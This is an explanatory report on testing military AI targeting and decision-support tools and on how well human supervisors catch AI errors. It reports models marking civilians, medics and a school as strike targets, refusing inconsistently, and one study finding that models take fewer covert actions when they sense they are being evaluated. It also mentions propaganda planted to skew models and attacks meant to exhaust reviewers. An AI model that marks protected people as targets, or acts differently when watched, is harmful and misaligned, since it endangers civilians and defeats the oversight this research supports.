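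Testers can also plant known errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar method in airport security, called Threat Image Projection. The system adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and, when a screener detects one, immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must have more training. Because testers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that was caught, which they cannot do in ordinary work, where the total number of errors is unknown. However, this does not measure how often the model makes errors by itself.

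The planted errors also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected images look wrong because of visual artifacts or unlikely scenarios. A screener might then spot the fake without being good at spotting real threats. Military testers could reduce this problem by reusing errors the model made in shadow mode.

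Planting errors may also make people more vigilant. People tend to miss things that appear rarely, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planted targets help them find rare real ones. If they do, users will catch a higher share of errors in an exercise full of planted ones than the same users would in operations without them.

Replaying cases helps testers judge whether an intervention was necessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how the self-driving car company Waymo simulates what its car would have done if the test driver had not taken over. The simulation uses the recorded movements of the car and other road users up to the takeover and predicts the next few seconds. Waymo looks for collisions and near misses in each case, and combines the results to estimate how well its cars perform on the road. A military tester could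 do the same after a safety pilot takes control of an aircraft. Replaying a rejected strike plan would be much harder, because the consequences could take hours to unfold and depend on how the enemy reacted. Replay also covers only cases where someone intervened, so it cannot find errors that nobody noticed.

### Comparing people, models and teams

The fullest design compares people alone, the model alone and people using the model, all on the same cases. Testers need all three results because adding a person does not guarantee an improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people using AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone. But the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

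The team's accuracy can also rise while human supervision gets weaker. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. People corrected the AI's errors less often with the forms of assistance tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Crews often improve with practice, so a comparison is fairer if chance decides which cases come with AI advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw the recommendation of a risk-scoring formula in a randomly chosen subset of about 1,900 hearings. The researchers could not observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation let them work around the missing information:

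unnecessary cash bail = defendants who would have behaved well without it − defendants released without it who did behave well

The first number on the right is unknown, but it should be about the same share of cases with and without the recommendations, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore learn whether the recommendations changed the judge's error rate without knowing that rate. For the formula deciding alone, they could calculate only a range.

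The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendations in about 70 percent of cases when the judge did not see the recommendations and 76 percent when the judge did. Seeing them did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. An armed force that measured only how often its officers followed the software could mistake a similar increase in agreement for progress.

The comparison's value as evidence about supervision depends on how people and software divide the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that if people mostly oversee the AI's work, a better team result indicates that their oversight helps, but if they mostly work in parallel on separate tasks, the result is not evidence about oversight. The paper also warns that these experiments are expensive because they need skilled participants and matching sets of tasks, though adding a test of the AI alone costs little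 once a human baseline exists. Some of the Air Force's sprints already have such a baseline.

### Why supervisors may do better in a test

Even a carefully measured catch rate applies only to people working as the test participants did. The operators in the Air Force's experiments expected mistakes, knew that others were watching, and had to report faults as part of their job. An officer managing a battle after six months with the same tool may have seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row. She will probably have less time for each case and no developer to ask.

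Testing with ordinary users easily removes some of these advantages. The Department of Defense guidebook says to judge the quality of training on representative troops, not on engineers, contractors or specially selected "golden" crews. The same advice should apply to measuring catch rates. An engineer who knows that a model confuses fuel trucks with launchers will check for that mistake, while an ordinary analyst may not know to look for it.

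The loss of attention that comes with long use is harder to reproduce in a test. The guidebook warns that troops often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and recommends considering evaluations of both the people and the system after fielding. A two-week experiment cannot show a decline that takes months. Approval records can't reliably show it either. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise as a system becomes more reliable and also as approval becomes routine. They want operators to record why they reject recommendations, which would help explain the rejections but would not reveal bad recommendations that everyone accepted.

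Test supervisors are not always better placed to catch mistakes than operational crews. Many participants in the Air Force's third sprint worked on unfamiliar problems, and a crew with months of practice and good local knowledge might catch mistakes that they missed. Testers therefore have no standard amount by which to lower a catch rate from an exercise. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers could still get a more realistic figure by having ordinary crews work full shifts at wartime speed, with a few errors planted at unannounced times, and by repeating the measurement after the crews have used the system for several months.

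## Why can a model that passed its tests still fail in operation?

Test results apply to the conditions of the test. The kidney-obstruction model failed in its silent trial because the new patients and images differed from the stored ones, although nobody had changed the model. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

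### Distribution shift and misplaced confidence

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said that an experimental target-recognition program had performed well in perfect conditions and then failed in a new setting. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, developers had trained the program to find a single surface-to-air missile seen from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported about 90 percent confidence.

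That program is in the past, and its accuracy is not evidence of how present models perform. The angle and the number of missiles also changed at the same time, so the published account doesn't show how much each contributed. The usual remedy is to train on more varied images. Real pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce, so HotHardware suggested generating synthetic ones. This helps with any viewing angle the developers think of, but they may not think of every condition that will arise in a war.

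Simpson had expected the low accuracy and was more troubled by the confidence. A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the outputs with a score of 90 percent are correct. Supervisors with too much to check can use such scores to decide what to examine. Suppose analysts examine only the detections that score below 80 percent. Out of 100 detections scored at 90 percent, they would miss about 10 errors if the model were well calibrated. With Simpson's program, they would miss 75, if his 25 percent is the share of detections that were correct. The analysts' catch rate would be zero in both cases, because they would not examine any of these 100 detections.

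Analysts who examined everything would do better, though a high confidence score might still sway someone looking at a blurred image. The false confidence also deprives users of a warning, since they would have known something was wrong if the scores had fallen to 25 percent when the angle changed. Checking calibration during a test only partly solves this, because the scores, like the detections themselves, can be accurate in test conditions and become inaccurate when conditions change.

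### The Vals AI study

Distribution shift is harder to spot in general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, because outsiders rarely know what images the developers trained them on. US forces nevertheless used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), which argues that adoption has far outpaced the ability to test them.

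The San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI published the most detailed public test of such models on military images, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, on 17 November 2026. In it, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers on drone images, a simulated battlefield survey and satellite photographs.

For the drone images, the testers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked the models to mark military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that they used an image model to make the scenes look real and also included genuine drone footage from the war.

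The models differed widely in how often they marked targets. On plain requests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 percent of responses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 percent and its Sonnet 5.5 in 36 percent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Albeu reports 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 6 percent for its GPT-6 Astra. These percentages measure how often a model marked something, not how often it was wrong. A model that correctly marked one tank in every image would score 100 percent, and one that refused every request would score zero.

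Vals AI reports that the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets, although the laws of war protect all of them. Among the published examples that NDTV describes, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medics as targets, and it marked 14 civilians in one image.

In the battlefield survey, models worked through a long series of images and reported whether people were visible. When a model reported people, the researchers showed it the same place after a simulated strike. Most models carried on. Opus 5.5 eventually stopped, but only after helping to identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that its refusal included the words "I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner". Refusals were inconsistent throughout the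 study, so even an authorised military user could not rely on such a model to stop at the right moment or to finish a legitimate task. A test that showed the model one image at a time would have missed this behaviour.

The satellite photographs, taken in 2024 and 2025, showed part of Minab, in southern Iran, where a US strike hit a primary school in February 2026. When they were taken, a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers asked the models to mark military targets and counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. They ran 32 trials for each model in each condition, and repeated the exercise with a different description of the task's purpose.

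| Model | School marked, plain request | School marked, different description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 32 | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 (28%) |

On plain requests, Opus 5.5 marked the school at double the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's models never marked it on these requests, but CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that they mostly returned empty lists or refused. A model that marks nothing also misses every real target. When the description changed, the same models marked the school in 28 to 41 percent of trials, so their earlier zeros are poor evidence that they could tell what the building was.

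The number of trials also limits what the table can show. A model that marked the school 9 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in 32 trials. The difference between 22 and 23 is not meaningful. Every trial used the same school, which is right beside a military compound, so the rates may be much higher than they would be for an ordinary school on a residential street.

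Vals AI says it did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, performance in real US military workflows or effectiveness in a deployed weapon, and it did not ask the models to decide on strikes. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI considered general-purpose models still too slow, and too demanding of computing power, for live targeting from a drone. The researchers also had no access to the versions that companies tailor for government customers, and no human reviewed the outputs. The study is therefore evidence about uncorrected commercial models, and it does not show how many of these errors a trained analyst would have stopped.

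The companies received the results on 1 November. Anthropic called them "not acceptable" and said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules. It said it bans users who do this and had begun building further safeguards before the report came out. It also said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in real military operations, and that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break its policies and is working on updates that cover drones and drone software.

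These replies mostly address people who should not be using the models this way. But banning accounts does not affect a defence ministry with a contract, and training a model to refuse more often would make it mark fewer schools without making it better at recognising them.

### Enemies and old data

An enemy can look for a model's weaknesses and exploit them, whereas weather and viewing angles change regardless of those weaknesses. Suppose a model finds 95 of 100 launchers in a test and misses the only five under one kind of netting. If the enemy learns this and covers every launcher with that netting, recall could fall from 95 percent to zero. The test result was accurate, but it depended on the netting being rare, and the enemy controls how common it is in operation.

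Language models can be deceived too, through text. In a Democracy Now! interview, the presenter cited a warning by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that Russian and Chinese operations were publishing propaganda to skew these models' outputs. An officer who checked a model's answer against its sources might then find several that supported it without realizing that all of them had been planted.

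*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and vulnerability to adversaries are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for good oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded. It recommends certification to expose these weaknesses before the government awards a contract. This is mostly right, since an analyst can't repair a model that misses objects under netting. But an analyst who knows about that weakness can search the netted areas by eye, so tests that find such weaknesses help supervisors as well as designers.

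A model can also label an image correctly when the image is out of date. If a barracks has become a clinic since the satellite passed over, a model that labels the old image "barracks" would still pass an image test, because testers normally pair each image with the correct answer for the day it was taken. The supervisor sees a label that matches the image and approves it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that corrupt or outdated data can pass straight into decisions to use force even when a person is formally in control. Accounts of the strike on the Minab school, including Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, also mention outdated data.

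Testers can look for this weakness by planting stale records in an exercise and checking whether the software detects the old dates or its users notice them. But fresh data alone does not prevent errors. In the Vals AI study, Opus 5.5 marked the school in most trials even though the photographs were recent.

### Wording and chance

The OpenAI results in the Minab test also show how much can depend on the wording of a request. With photographs of the same place, the three models went from zero errors to between 9 and 13 in 32 trials when the task was described differently. Soldiers phrase requests in their own ways, often in a hurry, so a test that uses one carefully written request covers only a small part of what they will send the model. Developers can reduce the variation by giving users a button or a form that always sends the same text. This removes some of the flexibility that makes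 a language model attractive, but it lets testers examine the system much more thoroughly.

A model can give different answers to identical requests. Opus 5.5 left the school unmarked in 10 of its 32 trials on plain requests, so a tester who ran the request only once would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing no error and might have recorded that the model handled the site correctly.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated.

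### Open-ended tasks and groups of agents

The Air Force program had a single task, so testers could at least list the ways a missile's appearance might vary. A general-purpose model may summarise reports, check a supply plan and compare strike options, all in the same day. Richard and colleagues explain that established test methods require limits on a system's behaviour, so that a sample of it can stand for the whole, though they have never required testers to list every possible behaviour. If users can ask for anything, testers have no clear population to sample from.

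Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares general-purpose models with Waymo's cars, which still work only in limited, carefully mapped places after years of collecting driving data and testing under human oversight. General-purpose models have had no similar preparation for battle, so there is no foolproof way to predict where they will do well or badly. An armed force could copy Waymo by approving a model for a few narrow tasks, but this would work only if the software or the commanders stopped people from using it for other tasks.

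Khlaaf goes further and calls generative AI a flawed technology that fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". A single figure is misleading for these models. In the Air Force's third planning sprint, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, and in the Minab test Opus 5.5 marked a school in 69 percent of trials. Her concern about unfamiliar wartime situations is stronger than the number, because a model's score on a tested task, good or bad, is weak evidence of how it will perform on an untested one.

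Agents widen the problem because they choose some of their own inputs and use each output as the input for the next step. A small early error can therefore misdirect the rest of the work. Many agents also keep a memory from one session to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next, even without an announced change. It may also call on other agents that joined the system after its approval.

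Groups of AI agents can produce errors that none of them would make alone. Suppose one agent notes that a building is possibly a headquarters. Another copies the note into a summary and drops the word "possibly". The first agent later finds the summary, treats it as a separate source and becomes more confident that the building is a headquarters. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this loop, and an officer checking for a second source could mistake the summary for one. Delegation between agents also speeds up the work, which leaves people less time to notice a failure before it affects the shared picture of the battle.

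### How model updates weaken test evidence

An update can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In the satellite part of its study, Vals AI compared models released about a year apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. Testers who expected the newer Claude to behave like the older one would have been badly wrong, and testers cannot apply a standard correction because Grok changed in the opposite direction.

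Jaff and Ozerov link the change in Claude to a new constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic published it in January 2026, and the researchers say it lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but successive models also differ in many other ways, including their training data and their skill with images, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Anthropic did not directly answer questions about the constitution's effect. An armed force that buys a commercial model can likewise measure a change in behaviour without being able to find out why it happened.

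An image classifier with fixed weights, the internal numbers set by training, is much easier to track. It gives the same output for the same image until its developers retrain it. Testers can then run the old test images through the new version, often within hours, and compare the results label by label. Test results still become outdated when an enemy repaints its vehicles or a unit moves from desert to forest, but people can anticipate many of those changes.

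A company may replace its language model every few months, and each replacement may change the model's performance on every task at once, including tasks that nobody tested on the old version. Testers can quickly repeat tests that use stored questions and known answers, but not expert reviews of long written plans or experiments on how well people supervise the model. A supplier can also change a model's standing instructions or filters without releasing a new version, and its customers may not notice.

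An update can make a model and its supervisors less reliable together, even when the model itself improves. Suppose the old version is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and its supervisors catch 80 percent of the errors because they have learned that it confuses fuel trucks with launchers. Uncaught errors then remain in 1 percent of cases. The new version is wrong in only 4 percent of cases, but its errors are unfamiliar and the supervisors catch 40 percent of them. The rate of uncaught errors rises to 2.4 percent, and it will stay high until the supervisors learn what to look for. Still, new versions usually fix some faults, so refusing every update would mean keeping errors that the developers already know how to remove.

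Richard and colleagues propose stating in advance when test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. A new model version would be an obvious expiry condition, but evidence would then expire quickly, because the Department of War wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their public release. A two-week sprint with planted errors might just fit into that period, but measuring whether supervisors still catch errors after several months with the same model would take too long, and the model might be replaced before testers had an answer.

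## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most of the evidence about how well people check AI comes from laboratory and survey experiments. These experiments suggest that people catch most mistakes that are easy to check but miss many that are harder to check.

### Why people miss errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts a farm truck as a launcher. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example if the analyst overlooks a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. The experiments on drone strikes and aircraft described below measured only errors of commission, so they can't show how often people overlook things the system fails to flag.

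People also check less when they rarely find mistakes. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then letting it work unchecked once it was doing well. This is often a sensible way to save time, but it leaves people unprepared when a usually reliable system makes a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

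*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, relays an argument by John Zerilli and his co-writers that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because an error-prone system keeps people alert. This goes too far as a general rule. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its supervisors catch 80 percent of those errors, so that errors get through in 2 percent of cases. If the model's error rate fell to 1 percent and the supervisors stopped checking, fewer errors would get through than before. But the argument can hold for smaller improvements. If the error rate fell only to 5 percent and the supervisors stopped checking, more errors would get through.

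Rare errors are hard to spot, even for someone looking for them. An analyst who reviews 1,000 detections containing five errors has few chances to learn what the errors look like. Constant requests for approval make the task harder. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI industry's own evidence suggests that oversight of each action is already under strain. The paper also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A military enemy could try something similar by setting out cheap decoys, each of which produces another detection to review.

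Using an AI system for a long time can erode the skills needed to supervise it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. A person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Similarly, an analyst who has only ever reviewed the boxes an algorithm draws on images may be less able to find what it missed than one who has spent years searching whole images.

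An answer already on the screen can also sway people who don't particularly trust the software, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who sees the label "launcher" will tend to look for a launcher's features, and may find them in a blurred shape she would otherwise have called a truck.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement about a target. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had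 told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants, who saw the robot in person or as a projection. The second had 423 participants, all online. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second, but they almost never changed it when the robot agreed. Before the advice, they had been right in 72.1 percent of trials in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second. In the trials where the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the first and 41.3 percent in the second, which is lower than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

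The robot's human manner explains little of this. One version in the second experiment had no human features and showed its answer in a text box, much as ordinary military software might. People still changed their identification in 65.1 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them.

These alarming figures come from a task in which participants could hardly check the robot's advice. They saw each symbol for less than a second and could not look at it again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In that position it is reasonable to defer to a partner who seems competent, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Real analysts can often look at the image again or ask for another. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they did not recruit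 military specialists. The results are most relevant to claims that an analyst cannot verify in the time available, such as who is inside a building.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that was easier to check. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

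People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right.

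In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could use a guide to confirm the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials and civilians in 18.2 percent, based on the researchers' statistical model. As a share of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and civilians in 9.0 percent.

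This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist wrong advice, but it is hard to know whether military training is the reason. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and all came from one American institution. The task was a short, simple comparison, so the result may not hold for analysts near the end of a long shift.

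The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing, even though the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In ordinary life this difference would be a sign of well-calibrated trust, and Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way here too. But if an armed force tells its officers that a model has passed its tests, they may check it less.

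Experts can do much worse than the cadets when the judgement is difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

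| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone strikes | Hardly, because the evidence had disappeared | They changed 58 to 67 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Yes, but the judgement was difficult | With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent |
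| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Yes, but the judgement was difficult | With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | Yes, by matching shapes | They followed wrong advice in about 18 percent of cases |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes, by matching shapes | They followed wrong advice in about 8 percent of cases |

The experiments differ in many ways, so the table is only a rough comparison. But participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so that order can't explain why the drone participants deferred to the advice so much more often. A more likely reason is that the advice was harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output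 becomes harder to corroborate.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

A supervisor who catches some errors can still lower overall accuracy if she also overrules correct answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that, on average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

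That average conceals two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to itself (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review produced both outcomes:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
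| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. Supervision of an unreliable model works best when the supervisors are better at the task than the model, because they can use its good answers and reject the bad ones. If the model becomes better than they are, they may no longer be able to tell its mistakes from correct answers they hadn't thought of. In the 2024 Maven figures, soldiers did much better than the software. In the Air Force's third planning sprint, the best tool did much better than the participants, who might therefore have rejected good plans along with bad ones.

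An armed force could still have good reason to put a person in charge of a model that performs better alone, if that person stops its most serious errors. These experiments don't show whether people do this, because they compared overall performance without measuring serious errors separately.

Experiments with generative AI have produced the same average pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This loss apparently persists, although the earlier review had found no overall loss in its newest studies, a possible sign that the problem was disappearing.

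The second figure in the new analysis comes from only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The overall pattern is more believable because it is similar to the earlier review's.

### Checking language models and agents

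Studies of language models and agents mostly support the older findings, and they show how easily people can miss mistakes in work that looks finished. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

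*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. A complete record of an agent's actions gives supervisors more information, but it is therefore not enough to ensure that they catch its mistakes.

A military plan can contain the same kind of silent defect. For example, an order with reversed phase lines still looks complete, unlike one with a missing section. The staff at Fort Polk caught reversed phase lines, but they knew what the correct lines should be. The programming experiment also suggests that testers should not rely on asking officers whether they felt in control, because its participants felt confident while missing defects.

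The medical evidence is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias, relying on a language model even when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians with the chatbot were not copying its assessments, but the comparison did not measure how many of its mistakes they caught.

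There is less evidence from military settings. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Several distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. But what people say about their own caution is weak evidence of how they act, as the overconfident programmers showed. Someone who rejects a computer's moral advice might still accept its identification of a vehicle without much thought.

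### What helps people catch more errors

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer has some of the best experimental support as a way to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which mainly tests language models rather than people, summarises studies of people in which it did so. Holbrook and colleagues cite a successful experiment with a related set of measures, but the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants judged first and still gave way to the AI most of the time. The method takes extra time, and it probably works best when people can go back to the evidence, such as an image.

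The evidence that training helps people catch an AI system's mistakes is mostly indirect. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but the researchers did not assign people to training at random. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced medical training sharply reduced the odds of automation bias, but only 20 residents took part.

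These results suggest that skill at the underlying task helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they don't show that a general course about AI would do the same. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short introduction could increase reliance on AI, although they compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Military trainers would probably do better to have analysts practise on real mistakes made by the model they will use.

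Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 review that showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Accurate confidence scores could still help people decide what to check, but the scores can be badly wrong, as they were in the Air Force's target-recognition program.

The evidence on explanations is more mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could account for this. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A useful explanation for an analyst might therefore be the relevant part of the image with its date and coordinates. A fluent paragraph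 about why the object is probably a launcher could persuade her without helping her check whether it is one.

The drone and aircraft experiments tested people one at a time, so they can't show how much a second reviewer would add. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 16 percent. In practice, two analysts with the same training will probably miss many of the same errors, and someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a target may look less carefully. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer would help with the less careful checking, but both reviewers could still misread the same shadow.

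Planted errors are useful for measuring catch rates, but it is less clear that they raise them for long. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check more. The researchers could not tell whether such renewed attention lasts. An armed force could test this by planting errors often for one group and rarely for another, then comparing how many of the model's own errors each group caught.

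An armed force could divide the work between people and AI instead of asking people to check everything. For example, software could search images of open desert while analysts searched forests, where the software had performed badly in tests. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The evidence is limited, because only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried a fixed division, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Dividing the work might find more targets, but nobody would be checking the software's share, so the improvement would come partly from giving up supervision.

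### When people reject good advice

Supervisors can also trust a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. An analyst who has spent all morning rejecting boxes around ordinary trucks may reject the next box even though it contains a launcher. The War Zone reports that in a DARPA test several years ago, a pilot switched off an AI tool before it could assist him because he was convinced it would endanger him. The published account does not show how the tool would have performed, so he may have been right.

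Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians and found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. Yet the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources.

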